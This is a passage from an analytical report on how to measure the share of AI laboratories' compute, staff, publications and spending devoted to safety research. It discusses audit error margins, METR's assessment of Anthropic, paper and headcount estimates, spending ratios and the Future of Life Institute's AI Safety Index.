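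The last step is a third-party audit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor should check first that the compute they can see matches the claimed allocation, and second that the company has no compute they can't see. For Anthropic's 6 percent figure, the first check matters more.

### An error as large as the share

Larsen and Dean argue that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to cheat. They think an auditor could keep the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. Anthropic's safety share is also about 6 percent, but the two figures are unrelated.

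If the 6 percent margin of error is a proportion of each reported number, it matters little, since a reported safety share of 6 percent would mean a true share between about 5.6 and 6.4 percent. If it means 6 percent of the company's total compute, it is larger than the share the sample company uses for all non-capabilities R&D, and the company could report using 4 percent for safety when it used none.

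The same error is much less serious for a limit on capabilities research. With 6 points of error, the sample company's 64 percent for capabilities R&D could be 70, and its 19 percent after a cut could be 25. An auditor could still tell that the company had made a big cut. But under the 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean use in their estimate, a company could do 40 percent more capabilities work than the rules allowed.

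Some reporting errors distort a safety share more than others. Suppose the sample company hides capabilities work equal to another 6 percent of its compute. Its true safety share is then 4 units out of 74 instead of 4 out of 68, or 5.4 percent instead of 5.9. The change is small because the hidden work only enlarges the denominator. But if the company has mislabeled capabilities work as safety research, the true share could be as low as zero.

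The random sample of 30 projects protects fairly well against crude mislabeling. If a tenth of the compute labeled as safety went to capabilities work, the chance that none of the 30 projects came from that tenth would be about 4 percent. If a twentieth did, the chance would be 21 percent. An auditor would almost certainly catch a company whose safety research was mostly fake, as long as the project descriptions were honest enough for the auditor to recognize a mislabeled project.

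The sample helps much less with work that has both effects, because an accurate description of the interpretability project would look like safety research to most readers. Larsen and Dean say that problems such as misclassified capabilities work and capabilities work on computers outside the company can arise without deliberate deception. They propose that companies explicitly state that they are doing neither. They also say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan, which they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

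### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the closest thing to an outside inspection of Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's AI research. It does not examine how the company divides its compute between safety and capabilities, so it is not an audit of the 6 percent.

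METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks from August 12, held around fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on training compute and headcount. METR took no payment, though it used Claude for free. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the data included "training compute in each domain". This suggests that Anthropic will show evaluators the kind of records a compute audit needs.

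Companies can restrict what evaluators publish. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. A compute audit would face the same conflict, because project descriptions and chip-conversion ratios could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. An auditor with the same rights could at least confirm the share of compute spent on safety without publishing the underlying records.

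Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators based at the company monitor measurements like these. The 6 percent figure would be a good one to check first, preferably with a few more weeks of data.

METR's main finding also affects how much a constant share can achieve. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. At twice the rate, progress that used to take a year takes six months, so safety researchers have half as long to study each level of capability. The same progress would take about nine months at 1.3 times the rate and four months at 3 times. AI presumably speeds up safety research too, and the company's total compute has been growing, so the real loss is smaller. There could even be a gain if safety work is easier to automate than capabilities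 work.

### Comparing companies

Anthropic's figure would be more useful next to equivalent figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. IT之家 reports that Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes, and says that comparisons between laboratories still need common methods and independent verification.

OpenAI's 20 percent overhead for monitoring isn't comparable to Anthropic's share, because it is a percentage of the inference being monitored and because monitoring isn't research. Even two figures with the same base could mislead. Suppose a competitor reported that 12 percent of its R&D compute went to safety, twice Anthropic's share. If it counted half of its work that advances both safety and capabilities, the 12 percent could consist of 3 percent for pure safety research and half of the 18 percent that went to such work. Anthropic's rule excludes work that advances both, so the competitor's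 share under that rule would be 3 percent.

Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies should publish how much compute they used to train each of their models, a figure they already have. These figures would not show how much compute went to safety, but outsiders could use them to check a company's reported R&D compute. If the reported amount for a year were smaller than the compute it took to train the models released that year, the report would have left something out.

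## Outside estimates of safety's share

Anthropic appears to be the only leading company that has published how much of its R&D compute goes to safety. For the others, outsiders have to infer safety's share from papers, staff lists and company accounts. Papers probably overstate that share, staff counts probably understate it, and company accounts hardly show it.

### What the laboratories publish

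In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke looked at 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, but DeepMind's index starts in 2023. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a publication as safety if the probability for safety was above one half, then fitted a curve for each company to show how safety's share of publications changed over time.

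Safety's share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI, and rose slightly at DeepMind, where much of the work was on applications. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. But the samples are small, and the companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. The method also gives a short post the same weight as a major paper, which Finke considers its biggest fault.

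A commenter objected that public data can't answer the question at all, because the relevant figure is safety's share of work on the most capable language models, and companies publish little of that work. They rarely share research that would help a competitor build a better model, but many still publish commercially useful safety research. Finke, who had never worked at a laboratory, had expected successful capabilities results to be published anyway, perhaps six months late, but the commenter replied that they mostly aren't.

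If the commenter is right, the error can be large. Suppose a laboratory finishes 6 safety projects and 94 capabilities projects, and publishes 4 safety papers and 8 capabilities papers from them. Safety is then 6 percent of its research but 33 percent of its publications. If the laboratory becomes more secretive and publishes only 4 capabilities papers, safety's share of publications rises to 50 percent, even though the research is the same. This could partly explain the rise at OpenAI.

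Other errors each affect only one company. DeepMind publishes much scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share compared with the others. Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment site that Finke's program didn't read. Finke accepted that a second version should include them. Until then, the decline at Anthropic is weak evidence that the company does proportionally less safety research, especially since its product teams may have started to write more.

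*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger count, covering Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from January 2020 to March 2025. It lists 383 papers from these companies on safety and reliability and 2,157 on generative AI as a whole, which makes the safety share 18 percent. However, the study's overall total of 9,439 papers adds up only if the 2,157 excludes the safety papers, which would make the share 15 percent. For the six American universities in the study, the share is 13 percent if the generative AI total includes the safety papers and 12 percent if it doesn't.

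The higher share at the companies fits the suspicion that they leave some capabilities work unpublished, though they may also do more safety research than universities. Both shares are high partly because Strauss and colleagues count anything that makes a model more reliable as safety research.

### One to three percent of AI papers

The best-known figure for the whole field is much lower, at 1 to 3 percent of AI publications. It appears in the *Science* version of the one-third call, where Bengio and colleagues cite two sources for it, both from Georgetown University.

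The low end comes from Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They used a map that groups scientific papers by which other papers they cite. A keyword search found 42 groups that might be about safety, and they narrowed these to eight by reading titles and abstracts. The eight groups held 15,197 papers, or 0.8 percent of the more than 1.9 million papers in groups that were mostly about AI. They reported this share as "less than 1 percent".

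Toner and Acharya's count could be too high or too low, because the eight groups include some unrelated papers and miss relevant ones elsewhere. Little of the research they counted is alignment in the sense of controlling very capable systems. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples, such as photos subtly altered so that a program misidentifies them. The third-largest is mostly about robots that learn by watching people, and Toner and Acharya found research of that kind an awkward fit for "AI safety".

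The other source is the research almanac of Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2 percent of AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* put the share at 5 percent for American authors and 1 percent for Chinese authors between 2017 and 2021. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. Neither Georgetown source has a headline figure of 3 percent, so the upper end of the range probably allows for error in ETO's 2 percent.

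With data through 2023, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* raised the count of safety articles to about 45,000 over six years, but safety's share stayed at about 2 percent because the rest of AI research had grown too. ETO uses a very broad definition of safety and trained a model to find articles that fit it. The model sometimes flags articles that don't fit, which pushes the estimate up. The estimate also leaves out unpublished company research, which has an unknown effect but probably pushes it up too.

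The 2 percent figure is now out of date for the leading conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025.

| Year | Safety papers | Percent of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0 |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4 |

Silva's definition is narrower than ETO's. It covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, but not ordinary reliability or most work on bias, which fall under other categories. A second model, from a different developer, matched 98 percent of the original model's decisions about which papers to keep for closer reading. When the two models gave different labels, a human reviewer chose the original model's label in 73 percent of cases.

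ETO's 2 percent covers AI research of every kind worldwide, while Silva's 6.4 percent covers papers at selective conferences, so the difference between them doesn't show how much safety's share grew. Silva's series is a better guide to that growth, and it shows the share roughly quadrupling in two years.

Even so, only 23 percent of the safety papers over the six years were about alignment training, which trains AI to do what people intend, or scalable oversight, which means supervising work that people can't easily check. If the proportion was the same in 2025, papers on these two topics were about 1.5 percent of all accepted papers that year. Another 28 papers in total dealt with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Silva's main complaint is that safety research ignores harm to Black people, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race.

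Databases of papers are a poor way to study a particular laboratory. ETO's *AI safety* ranks companies by the number of safety articles they published from 2019 to 2024, and its top ten includes IBM and the German car-parts maker Robert Bosch, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, the large database they started from, and had to collect them from the company's site.

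### How many people work on safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed recent staff count, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worldwide work on technical AI safety, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The 600 include 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The UK AI Security Institute has 50.

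The author made "an intuitive guess" after looking at each organization's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. For large companies, the count covers teams that work full time on advancing technical safety or interpretability. It leaves out engineers who spend part of their time on safety, and there may be many of them.

Several readers thought the company figures were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that the new post had raised the numbers for earlier years, and asked whether the current total might also need to rise by 50 to 100 percent, to between 900 and 1,200. The author replied that the revision came partly from a change of method, because the new model counts an organization's present staff in every year since it was founded. Some undercount still seems likely. *Safety Research & Resources* quotes an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a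 career-advice nonprofit, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, counting researchers at the big laboratories and universities.

AI companies could easily report how many of their own staff work on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked them roughly how many full-time technical employees their safety research teams had. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it described that team's work as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but didn't give their sizes, and the published responses contain no answer from Google DeepMind.

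OpenAI's answer suggests that 15 people is too low an estimate. It lists eight areas of safety research, including interpretability, dangerous capabilities and scheming, which would leave fewer than two people for each. At Anthropic, the transfer of more than 100 engineers in November would have more than tripled a safety staff of 40, so Anthropic presumably counts many people as safety staff that the analysis doesn't.

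### Spending ratios

A popular claim is that the world spends $2,000 on making AI more powerful for every $1 on making it safe. According to Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, the technology critic Tristan Harris repeated it on the podcast Modern Wisdom and attributed it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. People cite the ratio without giving a year, defining safety or showing how it was calculated, and there may be no published calculation.

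The ratio of $2,000 to $1 could be right if the two sides cover very different things. If the 600 technical researchers cost $300,000 each per year, an invented figure, they cost $180 million a year in total. Two thousand times that is $360 billion, which could be right if it includes building data centers for the whole industry. But the $1 would then leave out most of the compute that companies use for safety research, and the $2,000 would include a lot of spending on serving customers. The ratio is almost certainly wrong as a description of how a laboratory divides its research budget.

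People also use shares of papers as if they were shares of money. Bengio and colleagues give their figure of 1 to 3 percent immediately after writing that humanity puts far less into safety than into making AI more powerful. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, estimated that 2 percent of papers at top machine learning venues were relevant to safety, and wrote that most of the other 98 percent were about building more powerful systems faster. That would be a ratio of up to 49 to 1 in papers, but the ratio in spending may be different, because a university project that runs on a few chips and an experiment that uses thousands can each produce one paper.

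Company accounts are at least in money. Epoch AI has broken down spending at three companies:

| Company and period in 2025 | Total spending | R&D compute (percent) | Serving customers (percent) | Staff (percent) | Other (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | $9.7 billion | 42 | 28 | 30, including other | In staff |
| MiniMax, January to September | $314 million | 45 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
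| Z.ai, January to June | $312 million | 59 | 3 | 23 | 15 |

The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they had to publish before selling shares in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic, which Epoch AI calls somewhat speculative, come from press reports about the company's own projections.

The breakdown sorts costs by what the company bought, such as computing time or labor, and has no category for safety. An hour on a chip costs the same whether a researcher uses it to study deception or to improve a model's programming ability. Better financial reporting in these categories would therefore make the totals more precise without revealing safety's share.

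Combining sources still gives a rough estimate for Anthropic. If the July 2026 figure of 6 percent of R&D compute also applied in 2025, safety research used about $250 million of compute that year. Forty researchers at $1 million each would add $40 million, bringing the total to about 3 percent of the company's spending. With 200 researchers, it would be a little under 5 percent. The 2,000-to-1 ratio, by contrast, would leave less than $5 million for safety, which would pay about five researchers and leave nothing for compute.

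### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its Index in July 2026, based on evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In existential safety, which covers research and plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, the best grade was a D+.

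The Index's experts grade practices such as testing, transparency and protection for whistleblowers, though Finke calls it a much better version of the publication count. Each expert decides how much weight to give an indicator. A company could earn a good grade with a small budget. The survey's questions about safety teams cover staff numbers but not spending. OpenAI did mention a $2 million program of grants for outside research on AI and mental health, which has little to do with alignment.

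Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey, though xAI had answered the previous one. The experts had only public information about these four, so a low grade can reflect secrecy as well as poor practice. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell the two apart.

The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These pledges were about conduct, so weakening them doesn't show that safety's share of spending fell. OpenAI and Anthropic still slowed down voluntarily, OpenAI in August and Anthropic in November.

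Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts, including Russell, share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models openly. These are reasons to be careful with the grades, but they hardly affect the survey answers, which the companies wrote themselves.

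### Different answers for the same company

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of publications, trend to 2025 | Falling | Rising | Rising slightly |
| Technical safety researchers, 2025 estimate | 40 | 15 | 30 |
| Safety's share of R&D compute | 6 percent | Not published | Not published |
| Index grade, July 2026 | C+ | C | C |

Anthropic has the most safety researchers and the best grade, yet safety's share of its publications is falling. These findings are compatible. For example, if a company goes from 20 safety researchers out of 100 to 40 out of 300, its safety team doubles but safety's share falls from 20 to 13 percent. A ranking by number of researchers favors large companies, and the trend in safety's share of publications depends on how fast a company's other publications grow.

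Safety makes up 15 to 18 percent of the five companies' papers in the count by Strauss and colleagues, but only 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute. The paper count uses a broader definition of safety and probably misses a lot of secret capabilities work. Even if every company published everything and used the same definition, safety's share of papers would probably be higher than its share of compute, because safety papers tend to need less compute than training a new model.

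Estimates of safety's share at Google DeepMind could be too low or too high. Counting the company's scientific papers makes safety look like a smaller part of its work on language models than it is, while leaving out unpublished work on Gemini makes it look larger. Finke had also heard from safety researchers at the company that they found it harder than others to get resources or permission to publish, and missing safety papers would make the share look too small. Without company figures for staff or compute, outsiders can't tell which of these errors is the largest.
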